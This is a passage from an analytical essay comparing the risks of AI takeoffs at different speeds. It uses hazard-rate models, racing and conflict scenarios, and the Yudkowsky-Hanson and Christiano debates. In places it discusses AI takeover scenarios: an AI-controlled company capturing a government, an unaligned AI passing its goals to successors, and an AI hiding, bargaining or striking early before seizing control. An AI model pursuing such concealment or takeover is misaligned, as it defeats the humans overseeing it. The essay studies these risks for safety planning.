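A project can build up such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything that others publish and keep its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secrets then has the most ideas to work with, even if it produces only a small share of the total. Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because spies and indiscreet employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make a bomb. He also thinks investors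 can be patient enough that a company doesn't have to sell its discoveries. His example is DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in takeoff. The front-runner's lead shrinks from one year to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months equals 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. These figures require a bigger speed-up than the ten to a hundred times he started with, which would make six months equal five to fifty years. Other developers could form a coalition against the leader, but he thinks sharing research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, and a successful coalition would be a single group with decisive power.

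Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument because a lead measured in months shrinks when everyone speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he nevertheless guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He thinks the company, probably already under the control of its own AIs, might take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting it. Christiano, whose picture of takeoff Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought it less plausible that a company could.

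Bostrom gave a simpler example in which takeoff takes twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader finishes in month twelve. The runner-up doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen, so the leader has three months to disable the runner-up. This assumes the runner-up can't copy enough of the leader's work to catch up sooner.

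If a middling takeoff could plausibly end with a single winner, it loses part of its advantage over a very fast one. It would be worse only if the struggle to win did extra damage, since a takeoff of a few days would almost always end with a single winner too.

### No chance to correct mistakes

The most serious problem with preferring a very fast takeoff is that people could not correct anything once it began. If the first AI had a fault in its goals, or its developers had misunderstood the instructions they gave it, they might not find out until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom wrote that the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything unusual. It would depend entirely on preparations made before anyone had seen the AI.

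Better tools might help a little. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* suggests that in fifty years people could deliberate much more in two days than they can now, if they had better ways of pooling information and simple automated systems to help. But they would have to trust those tools while a far more capable AI might be interfering with them.

Like a very fast takeoff, a middling one doesn't guarantee that problems will be corrected, but it does leave time for some responses that don't require new institutions. A developer could notice strange behaviour in March and halt the next training run in April, or a government could shut down a data centre after an accident. A rival company watching the leader for signs of progress may also notice signs of trouble. For a middling takeoff to be worse than a very fast one, its harms have to outweigh this protection.

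### Which dangers grow with speed?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. If any of these dangers does not increase steadily with speed, a middling takeoff could be worse than a very fast one in that respect.

**Risks outpace responses.** Self-improvement would probably speed up AI development more than it would speed up safety research, discussion inside companies or society's response. The faster the takeoff, the worse this gets, because people lose the time for treaties first, then for patches and finally even for an emergency shutdown.

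**One bad AI could corrupt its successors.** An unaligned AI could deliberately pass its goals on to every later generation. It would need access to the training process more than time, so speed probably matters less here. Still, a slower takeoff would give developers more chances to inspect each generation, and rivals' separately trained AIs might escape the corruption.

**Society can't learn from weaker AIs.** Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. Faster takeoffs lose more of these lessons, but the harm is itself part of the danger. A failed attack with an AI-designed pathogen might lead governments to tighten their controls in time, while a successful one might kill a large part of humanity. In a very fast takeoff, such an attack might never happen, but society couldn't learn from it either.

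**The winner takes all.** Faster progress would increase this danger by widening the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. But the danger of conflict may be greatest in a takeoff of a year or two, because two sides are most likely to fight when the stakes are decisive and either could win.

Accidents with weaker AIs and fights between rivals are therefore the dangers that could peak at middling speeds. Ord also mentions possible restrictions on self-improvement, such as limits on monthly increases in AI ability and compulsory pauses at certain levels. If these only slowed a very fast takeoff to a middling one, someone who believes the strong version of the claim would want them to reduce the accidents and fighting as well.

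### What a defender has to show

One argument is that a very fast takeoff has a fair chance of going well because of work done beforehand. Such work would usually help in a longer takeoff too, since a company that knew how to give AI lasting good goals would still know how a year later. The very fast takeoff is safer only if the extra months would undo the benefit of that work, for example by letting a careless rival catch up.

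Suppose one of five developers has prepared well. If that developer starts the takeoff, a three-day takeoff leaves a safe AI in charge, while a two-year takeoff gives the other four time to build unsafe ones. But if a careless developer starts it, the careful one can do nothing in three days, though it might do a great deal if it had two years. This argument therefore favours the longer takeoff unless careful developers are likely to be in the lead.

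The other way is to argue that the added conflict does more harm than the added warning does good, a comparison the next section quantifies. War alone probably isn't enough to support this argument. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, and a war over data centres needn't threaten humanity's survival, whereas an uncorrected fault in a vastly superhuman AI might. For the argument to hold, conflict would have to do most of its damage indirectly, by pushing developers to keep using AIs they would have shut down if they had no rivals.

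## Models of how risk changes with takeoff speed

Added conflict and added warning can be weighed against each other only if both are measured in the same unit. Economists who study catastrophes use the hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Models built from hazard rates can show what conditions would make a middling takeoff the most dangerous kind, but not whether those conditions hold, because the AI in question doesn't exist yet and nobody has measured the hazard of running it.

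### Cumulative hazard

Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during the year is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

which comes to about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in December matters only if people got through November. At higher levels the difference is large. An H of 1 means a 63% chance of catastrophe, 1.39 means 75%, and 2 means 86%. Halving H from 1.39 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, not to 37.5%.

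Bostrom separated two sources of danger in *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with time because an AI has more chances to act against its developers' intentions in ten months than in one. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares takeoff to a climbing expedition in which each day spent high up and each stretch climbed carries some danger. A party that climbs at half the speed spends twice as many days on the mountain but covers the same ground.

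On this accounting alone, the fastest takeoff is the safest, because it has the least state hazard and no more step hazard than any other. A slower takeoff can be safer only if people use the time to reduce the hazards, or if hurrying makes the steps more dangerous.

### When faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same accounting to technology as a whole. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, each level of technology contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving through the levels faster reduces the total. Acceleration may raise the hazard for a while by bringing dangerous inventions forward, and people living at the time might think it was a mistake, but it would also end the dangerous period sooner. The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise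 catastrophe is certain in the long run.

The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and people may survive indefinitely. Above a certain rate of growth, the cumulative hazard increases without limit and the chance of long-run survival is zero. An AI takeoff could easily resemble this counterexample, since AI may speed up AI research far more than it speeds up legislatures.

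Speed doesn't change the cumulative step hazard, also called transition risk, if each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are under way. Going faster increases it if the risk rises more than in proportion to the pace. Suppose a company plans ten upgrades, and the monthly hazard is proportional to the square of the number of upgrades per month. Finishing in five months instead of ten quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the time, so the cumulative hazard doubles.

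2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a newer version of the text on this case. The safest rate of growth can then be finite, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to the abstract of the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the safest rate "may easily be high". Trammell and Aschenbrenner are writing about economic growth over the very long run, so a high growth rate doesn't correspond to any particular takeoff duration. But in this case, very slow progress lets state hazard build up and very fast progress makes the steps more dangerous, so the safest speed lies in between, where the strong version of the claim about takeoff puts the greatest danger.

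### A safest duration

A simple formula with invented numbers gives the same shape. Let a takeoff last T months, and let

H = hT + S·e^(−aT)

Here h is the state hazard per month, S is the step hazard of an instantaneous takeoff, and a is the rate at which extra time lets people make the steps safer. If, purely for illustration, S = 1, a = 0.05 and h = 0.001, each extra month removes about 5% of the remaining step hazard and adds 0.001 of state hazard.

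In this simple model, an instantaneous takeoff carries a 63% chance of catastrophe, and a two-year takeoff carries 28%. Risk is lowest, at about 9%, for a takeoff of around 78 months. At that length, another month would add as much state hazard as the step hazard it removed. Risk rises to 21% for a twenty-year takeoff, because small risks add up over 240 months and there is almost no step hazard left to remove. The safest duration is therefore intermediate, although at six and a half years it is a little longer than a middling takeoff.

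### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Gan builds a more detailed model in which the same effects compete. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is still well short of what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. Its main figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), where the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

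In words, the equations are:

- The pace of progress equals the current AI's research ability multiplied by the square root of the computing power that goes into capability research.
- Safety knowledge grows every month, and it grows faster when more computing power goes into safety research.
- The monthly hazard equals the state hazard of the current AI plus the step hazard of the current pace of progress, all multiplied by a factor that shrinks as safety knowledge grows.

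In the model, computing power doubles every six months. With the same computing power, an AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Progress accelerates, so the first half of the gain in ability takes fifteen months and the second half takes three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, and that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. The monthly hazard climbs from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

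At full speed, a company spends half its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on customers. A month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving all the computing power to safety would give safety research twenty times as much but make learning only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish.

The value of an extra month depends on when it comes. Pausing for a month at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, because the knowledge gained lowers the risk in every later period and the early AI isn't very dangerous to keep running. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual safety budget adds more hazard than it removes, because the current AI is already very dangerous and there is little future hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. Two takeoffs of the same length can therefore carry very different risks, depending on when the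 slow part comes.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn at the start becomes useless. The best time to begin a one-year pause then moves from the start to month nine, but the timing makes little difference. The risk is 27% with the later pause and 30% with an immediate one.

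The risk falls much further if the company spends the first year on nothing but safety research, then goes through the original 18 months of development a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of it to keep to the original pace and can put the rest into safety. The whole period takes 30 months. Gan calculates an 8% probability of catastrophe if safety research is only 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2%. The company could not serve customers during those 30 months, a restriction that may be hard to enforce.

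If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would generally increase risk. In Gan's example, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the takeoff to 30 months and adds 5.4 percentage points of risk, because people spend longer with dangerous AIs and learn nothing from them. A one-year pause at the very start, however, still lowers risk by 4.7 points, because the company restarts with more computing power and gets through the most dangerous stages faster. That result assumes step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

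In another of Gan's papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), whether slowing down helps is a question about the hazards and how productive safety research is, "not about preferences".

### Where the figures come from

Nobody has measured either the hazards or the productivity. The AI Futures Project gave its 75% figure "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. It was illustrating four ways the US government might slow its leading AI companies:

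- a temporary pause on improving frontier AI;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only AIs at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk each company may run, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

In the example, the risk cap reduces the chance of a takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. To set a figure for how quickly safety research reduces danger, Gan assumed that this whole reduction came from a one-year pause at the start, then calculated how much people would have to learn each month to produce it. Both the 40% and the resulting rate of 8.3% a month are guesses. The fall from 75% to 8% shows what follows from these judgments, which Gan distinguishes from estimates.

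Other people put the danger much lower than the AI Futures Project does. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Some of the difference is to be expected, because these figures aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

Gan also models a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, again with a 75% risk, to check whether the policies would still work if AI naturally developed more slowly. This can't show whether a 36-month takeoff is more or less dangerous than an 18-month one, because Gan assumes the same full-speed risk for both.

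### Racing companies

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), offers a better comparison of durations. It models several companies that each choose how much computing power to devote to capability research. Each company gains commercially from arriving early and considers only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. All of them always devote 5% of their computing power to safety research, so the differences in risk come from the pace of development.

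| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common limit on speed, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no commercial prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common limit on speed, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

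Risk falls steadily as the takeoff gets longer. Nearly all of these takeoffs are middling ones, so the category covers a very wide range of danger, and a warning about takeoffs of "months to a few years" may apply to only part of it. Gan finds that if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common limit still reduces it, to about 4%.

The table doesn't include a takeoff lasting days. Gan's model also leaves out most of what makes rivalry dangerous. Competition gives the companies in it a reason to hurry, but they never cut their safety budgets, sabotage one another or drag their governments into a war. The results therefore count against danger peaking at two or three years for technical reasons, but they can't rule out a peak caused by conflict.

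Gan reports one effect that would make short delays less useful in short takeoffs. If a 9-month takeoff carries the same 75% risk as an 18-month one, each month with a given AI is riskier. Near the full-speed pace, slowing down enough to finish a month later adds 0.064 of cumulative hazard through extra exposure in the 9-month takeoff, compared with 0.026 in the 18-month one. The extra safety knowledge removes about the same amount of hazard in each, 0.110 and 0.108 respectively, so slowing down still reduces risk overall. In a much shorter takeoff of equal danger, however, the added exposure would presumably outweigh the benefit of learning. Stretching a takeoff from one week to three weeks might then increase the risk, even if stretching it to three years would reduce it.

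### Bostrom's longest delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligent AI if safety research keeps making it less dangerous. He finds that the longest waits are best when safety research progresses at an intermediate-to-slow rate. If progress is very fast, the AI is soon safe enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting gains people little, so they might as well launch sooner, unless the risk is very high and safety hardly improves, in which case they should never launch. This result is about when to launch rather than how fast takeoff is, so it does not support the claim that middling takeoffs are the most dangerous.

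The invented formula produces a similar pattern. With h still at 0.001, the safest duration is 19 months when a is 0.3, 78 months when a is 0.05, and about 30 years when a is 0.003. When a is 0.001 or less, extra time never removes more hazard than it adds, so the safest duration is zero.

"Intermediate" in Bostrom's result describes the speed of safety research, while the strong version of the claim is about the speed of AI development. A long recommended delay means that the extra safety is worth the wait, and doesn't measure how dangerous the delay would be.

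Bostrom's aim is to give people who are alive today as many good years as possible, not to minimise the risk of catastrophe. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. The main harm from waiting is ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. Somebody whose only aim was to prevent extinction would give those deaths much less weight and usually wait longer. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had originally planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left this out to keep the length down.

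In the paper, Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers have a human-level AI to work on, then fast for about a year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out. Many of the paper's scenarios favour reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before launching it fully. If this is right, a takeoff of a year or two leaves time for much of the available safety progress, while a takeoff of three days leaves time for almost none.

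But Bostrom also thinks the world may become more dangerous during roughly the same months as the safety gains, because nearly human-level AI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control swarms of drones, or raise the stakes enough to start a major war.

### Adding conflict

Conflict between rivals is one of the dangers that could peak at middling speeds. Adding it to the earlier formula gives

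H = hT + S·e^(−aT) + (1 − e^(−T/3))·e^(−T/36)

Like the others, the conflict term is invented. A longer takeoff raises its first factor by giving rivals time to join in, and lowers its second by giving institutions time to restrain them. The times needed are set at 3 months for rivals and 36 months for institutions. Conflict adds very little risk to a three-day takeoff, the most to one of about eight months, and almost none to a twenty-year one.

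| Takeoff | No conflict, a = 0.05 | Conflict, a = 0.05 | Conflict, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days (T = 0.1) | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| 8 months | 49% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 years | 28% | 57% | 42% |
| 6.5 years | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| 20 years | 21% | 21% | 21% |

With slow learning (a = 0.05), the conflict term makes the strong version true. An eight-month takeoff is more dangerous than either a three-day or a twenty-year one. But the dangerous range is fairly narrow. Takeoffs longer than about 18 months are safer than a three-day one, so a two-year takeoff falls outside that range even with numbers chosen to produce a dangerous middle.

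With fast learning (a = 0.3), people make AI safer by about 26% a month instead of 5%. Nothing else changes, including how harmful conflict is, but the most dangerous takeoffs are now fast ones. Risk is 63% or 64% for takeoffs lasting up to about two months, then falls as takeoff length increases to several years.

A middling takeoff is worse than a very fast one only if the conflict and exposure it adds raise the risk by more than its extra time reduces it. In the formula, conflict and exposure during an eight-month takeoff add 0.75 to the cumulative hazard, compared with an instantaneous takeoff. The extra time removes 0.33 if people learn slowly, which leaves the eight-month takeoff more dangerous, and 0.91 if they learn fast, which makes it safer. The two effects are equal when safety work removes about 16% of the remaining step hazard each month.

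Gan's assumed rates fall on both sides of that line. When safety research gets the usual 5% of computing power, it removes 8.3% of later hazard a month, which would make the eight-month takeoff more dangerous than an instantaneous one. When it gets all the computing power, it removes about 21% a month, which would make the eight-month takeoff safer. The comparison is rough because Gan's rates apply to state hazard as well as step hazard, but it suggests that the answer could depend as much on how developers use the time as on how much time they have.

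The result also depends on how destructive conflict is, and the invented numbers make it extremely destructive. A cumulative hazard of 0.75 from conflict would mean a 53% chance of catastrophe even if the AI itself were perfectly safe. For an eight-month takeoff to be more dangerous than an instant one, conflict alone would need to carry more than a one-in-four chance of catastrophe if learning is slow, and nearly 60% if learning is fast. War alone is unlikely to do that much damage, so most of the risk would have to come from developers growing careless with AI, which might also slow learning. The formula treats conflict and learning as independent, so it may understate the danger of a middling-speed takeoff.

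The assumption that institutions get steadily better at restraining rivals is also doubtful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need twelve months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement. Because computing power keeps growing, catching up would take less than six months after two years of the pause. The leading country would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to monitor its rival more closely to deter cheating.

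In Gan's example, after about 19 months enough monitoring would cost at least one of the countries more than it gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold for about 32 months, still shorter than the five-year pause planned in *AI 2040*. If agreements do weaken this way, the danger of conflict might fall during the first year or two of a long takeoff and then rise again.

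## The objection that middling speeds are almost impossible

A formula can give the risk for any takeoff duration, even one that could not occur. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improving AI would almost always either stall or accelerate far beyond a human pace. If he is right, an eight-month takeoff might be both the most dangerous kind and too unlikely to plan for.

Yudkowsky made the argument during a debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. The debate was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men used the word "foom" for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

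### The keyhole

Yudkowsky started from the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, it comes to the same amount every year, so the total gain is y = mt. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, those earn interest too, and the equation becomes dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt). At 10% a year, $100 becomes $600 after fifty years in the first case and about $14,800 in the second.

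Yudkowsky thought past progress had come from optimizers that stayed much the same while they worked. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or slowly accelerating rate. Human brains then built up knowledge roughly exponentially, without changing much themselves. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving the optimizer itself, so he saw no reason to expect the old curves to continue. Computing power was growing exponentially with people doing the research, and he thought it would be odd if it kept to the same curve once the improving computers took over that research.

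Reinvestment alone doesn't produce either a stall or an explosion. Money reinvested at 10% a year doubles about every seven years. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on an AI having a chain of loops, in which better algorithms, more hardware and a better understanding of AI theory all feed one another. If the first round of improvement adds one unit of ability and each later round adds 10% less than the one before, the total never exceeds ten units. If each round instead adds 10% more, the fiftieth adds more than a hundred units by itself. To keep progress at a human pace, returns would have to diminish by exactly the right amount, and continue to do so as the AI moved to new hardware and made new discoveries. Yudkowsky called this narrow set of conditions the soft takeoff keyhole. Ord allows for a less extreme outcome, in which self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress by some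 factor.

Yudkowsky also described sudden windfalls that could push a slow AI into rapid growth. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent more. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI of middling sophistication only ten times as fast at improving itself. At that rate, the fifty years of work would take five, just outside the middling range. Yudkowsky expected the AI to speed up further, because each later improvement would run on the larger hardware. Even so, the AI could spend a few years at close to a human pace without any finely balanced law of diminishing returns.

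### How narrow is the keyhole?

Critics and supporters sometimes take the argument to mean that middling speeds are almost impossible. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky used the words "unlikely" and "extremely narrow" but gave no percentage. His strongest statement appears in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects versions of the argument. There he wrote that he wanted to call the keyhole "ruled out by observed history to date", but he allowed for a few small loopholes.

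Yudkowsky came closest to quantifying this objection in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. The post describes a man who thinks he has a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or not, which gives one combination of balls as much weight as the millions of others combined. Yudkowsky thought people make a similar mistake about takeoff when they treat "at a human pace" as a large share of the possibilities. By his rounded figures, a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He thought an AI that foomed at all would probably need fewer steps than the lower figure or more than the higher one, because the range between them "isn't all that wide a target". He called this a fairly naive version of the argument.

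How unlikely a middling takeoff seems depends on the range of durations considered possible. Yudkowsky mentioned the scale from the Planck time, the shortest interval that means anything in current physics, to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 powers of ten, and the range from three months to three years covers just over one of them. If every power of ten were equally likely, a middling takeoff would have a probability of about 2%. But nobody expects a takeoff to finish within the Planck time. If the possible durations run from a minute to a thousand years, the same method gives 12%, and if they run from a day to a century, it gives 24%. None of these is a serious forecast, but the probability is close to zero only on the widest scale.

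Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on middling takeoffs being impossible. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the same debate, he again described a week to a century as a narrow window, but wrote that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He and Hanson were mainly arguing about whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else, and two years might be enough for that.

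### Replies from the first readers

One commenter thought Yudkowsky had offered a false choice, since m can take any value and no particular value separates fast from slow. This is correct for simple exponential growth. If a takeoff means a thousandfold improvement, it lasts 6.9/m years, so a takeoff of three months to three years doesn't require one exact value of m, but any value in the twelvefold range from about 2.3 to 28 a year. However, Yudkowsky doubted that growth would stay exponential, whatever m was. The more general equation dA/dt = kA^r separates the two questions, because r sets the shape of the curve and k sets its pace.

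Phil Goetz, who commented as Phil_Goetz6, thought Yudkowsky was claiming more than his method allowed. Yudkowsky had written that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress comes with jumps and bottlenecks, and feedback would magnify even small irregularities. Goetz replied that somebody who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. He was willing to accept that foom was probable, but he wanted to see equations with specific numbers if Yudkowsky was going to call it almost inevitable.

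Yudkowsky answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. In astronomy, a keyhole is a small region near the Earth where gravity would bend a passing asteroid's path so that it hits the planet on a later orbit. Astronomers who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still say that it will probably miss the keyhole, because the keyhole is small. He added that most of the universe is much colder or much hotter than people can survive, but people think of livable temperatures as normal because they have never lived anywhere else. In the same way, he thought, predicting that AI won't run on a human timescale sounds bold but only places it somewhere in the much larger range of other timescales.

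This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the comparison works only if nothing steers AI towards a human pace. Room temperature is rare in the universe but common in houses because people install heaters and thermostats. Goetz pointed out that AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people would do all the work of improving it at first, perhaps for many years, and it would still depend on them afterwards to build its parts. He questioned Yudkowsky's prediction only for the first year or decade, but a whole middling takeoff could fit within that time. Governments could also hold AI to a middling speed on purpose, with the kinds of caps and pauses that Ord and the AI Futures Project describe.

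Goetz also thought the keyhole argument was convincing only if the process contained no negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He could think only of bureaucracy, which slows economic growth in good times, but he blamed that on human stupidity and conflicting incentives that an AI wouldn't share. Goetz insisted diminishing returns were powerful. Chipmakers had needed exponentially growing investment to keep up a constant rate of progress, and he expected an AI that kept working on the single problem of improving itself to meet the same difficulty. He also thought both societies and AIs grow more complex until they can no longer foresee the results of their own actions.

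Strong diminishing returns could make the AI stall, as Yudkowsky's argument allows. A middling speed would need something that slows the AI more as it gets faster. A skydiver settles at a steady speed because air resistance increases until it matches gravity, and no one has to set it to exactly the right value. Factories and slow experiments could have a similar effect on AI, because they would take up a growing share of the time each improvement required as thinking became faster.

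### Hanson's doubts about self-improvement

Hanson questioned whether a small project could foom at all. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can take over most of the world's industries. He thought such bursts of improvement happen from time to time but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

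Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had been right about a great deal, but his tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

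Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, because what the team produced did too little to improve its ability to produce more. The mouse, for example, didn't make Engelbart smarter. An AI that redesigns itself would differ in this respect, but it might still need as many small insights as a large community produces.

Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to a single AI suddenly becoming far more powerful and killing or enslaving everyone, though he added that even 1% would be serious. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to spread through the economy over decades or centuries, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky expected a faster takeoff than the middling kind and Hanson a slower one, so neither of the main debaters thought a middling takeoff was the most likely outcome.

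### Would two years be enough warning?

Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was an unlikely upper limit for a takeoff. But even if it took that long, the commenter didn't expect people to react in time, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to seize control. This argument supports only the weak version of the claim, that a middling takeoff can end in catastrophe.

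Hanson was more hopeful. He wrote that if a foom took two years and people noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its work secret for two years, which would be difficult but had been done before. A reader of the exchange added that an AI whose growth was accelerating would look unimpressive for most of that time. The arithmetic supports this. With steady exponential growth, an AI that improves a thousandfold in two years has improved only 32-fold after one, which is roughly 3% of its final level. If the growth rate itself rises, the AI has improved even less by then.

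A longer foom also gives somebody else time to start one. The commenter who raised this suggested that competing AIs might prevent a takeover, though some people thought they would make things more dangerous. Goetz thought the duration would also change the AI's behaviour, because it affects how much danger the AI is in and how urgently it has to act. An AI that expected to be vulnerable for two years might have reason to hide, bargain or strike early, strategies it would hardly need if it expected to be vulnerable for only an afternoon.

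### Planning for an unlikely speed

Even if middling takeoffs are improbable, that alone isn't a reason to ignore them. Goetz gave an example with two situations, one with a 90% probability and the other with a 10% probability. A plan has a 1% chance of making the first survivable, but makes the second deadly, though people would have survived it without the plan. He thought adopting the plan would be unwise.

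Suppose that without the plan, everyone dies in the first situation and everyone survives in the second. The overall chance of survival is then 10% without the plan and 0.9% with it. The plan is worth adopting only if the probability of the second situation is below about 1%.

For takeoff, the plan might be a secret crash programme to build a safe superintelligence before anybody else builds an unsafe one. That might be the only hope if takeoff lasts three days, but if it lasts two years, the programme might frighten rivals into racing or attacking when they could otherwise have reached an agreement. On Goetz's figures, even a 2% probability of a middling-speed takeoff, which is the result of counting powers of ten back to the Planck time, would make the programme a mistake.

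Different numbers could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. If people's prospects were only slightly better in a middling takeoff than in a very fast one, the more probable case would deserve most of the effort. The commenter who doubted that anyone could react within six months suggested planning for the most dangerous situations that people could still survive. By that rule, middling takeoffs would deserve extra attention if preparation can do almost nothing about very fast ones, and less if the most useful preparation is work that must be finished before any takeoff begins.

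### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano revived the dispute ten years later in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will usually build it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and military power. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already changed, and he expected takeoff to be slow by his economic definition.

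He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Investors would also have a reason to build the earlier system. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would probably have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it, and earning enormous profits in those six months.

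Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in a written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a better one, but thought the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many neutrons each neutron produces, on average, in the next generation. At 0.999 the reaction dies away and at 1.001 it grows without limit, although the two reactors are almost identical.

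The comparison doesn't establish how long growth takes, because that also depends on the length of a generation. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number doubles about every 693 generations. That takes less than a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, and nearly two years if it lasts a day. An AI that needed weeks of training and testing for each round of improvement could pass the critical point and still leave people time to notice.

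Yudkowsky's main historical example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for usefulness, whereas AI developers would, so they would find useful abilities earlier and improve them more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed his point, which was that evolution produced humans with relatively few genetic changes. Small changes in design can therefore sometimes produce enormous gains in ability, he argued, and AI developers might come across one. In 2008 he had called the example only a light suggestion of a threshold, because millions of years had left time for much complicated adaptation.

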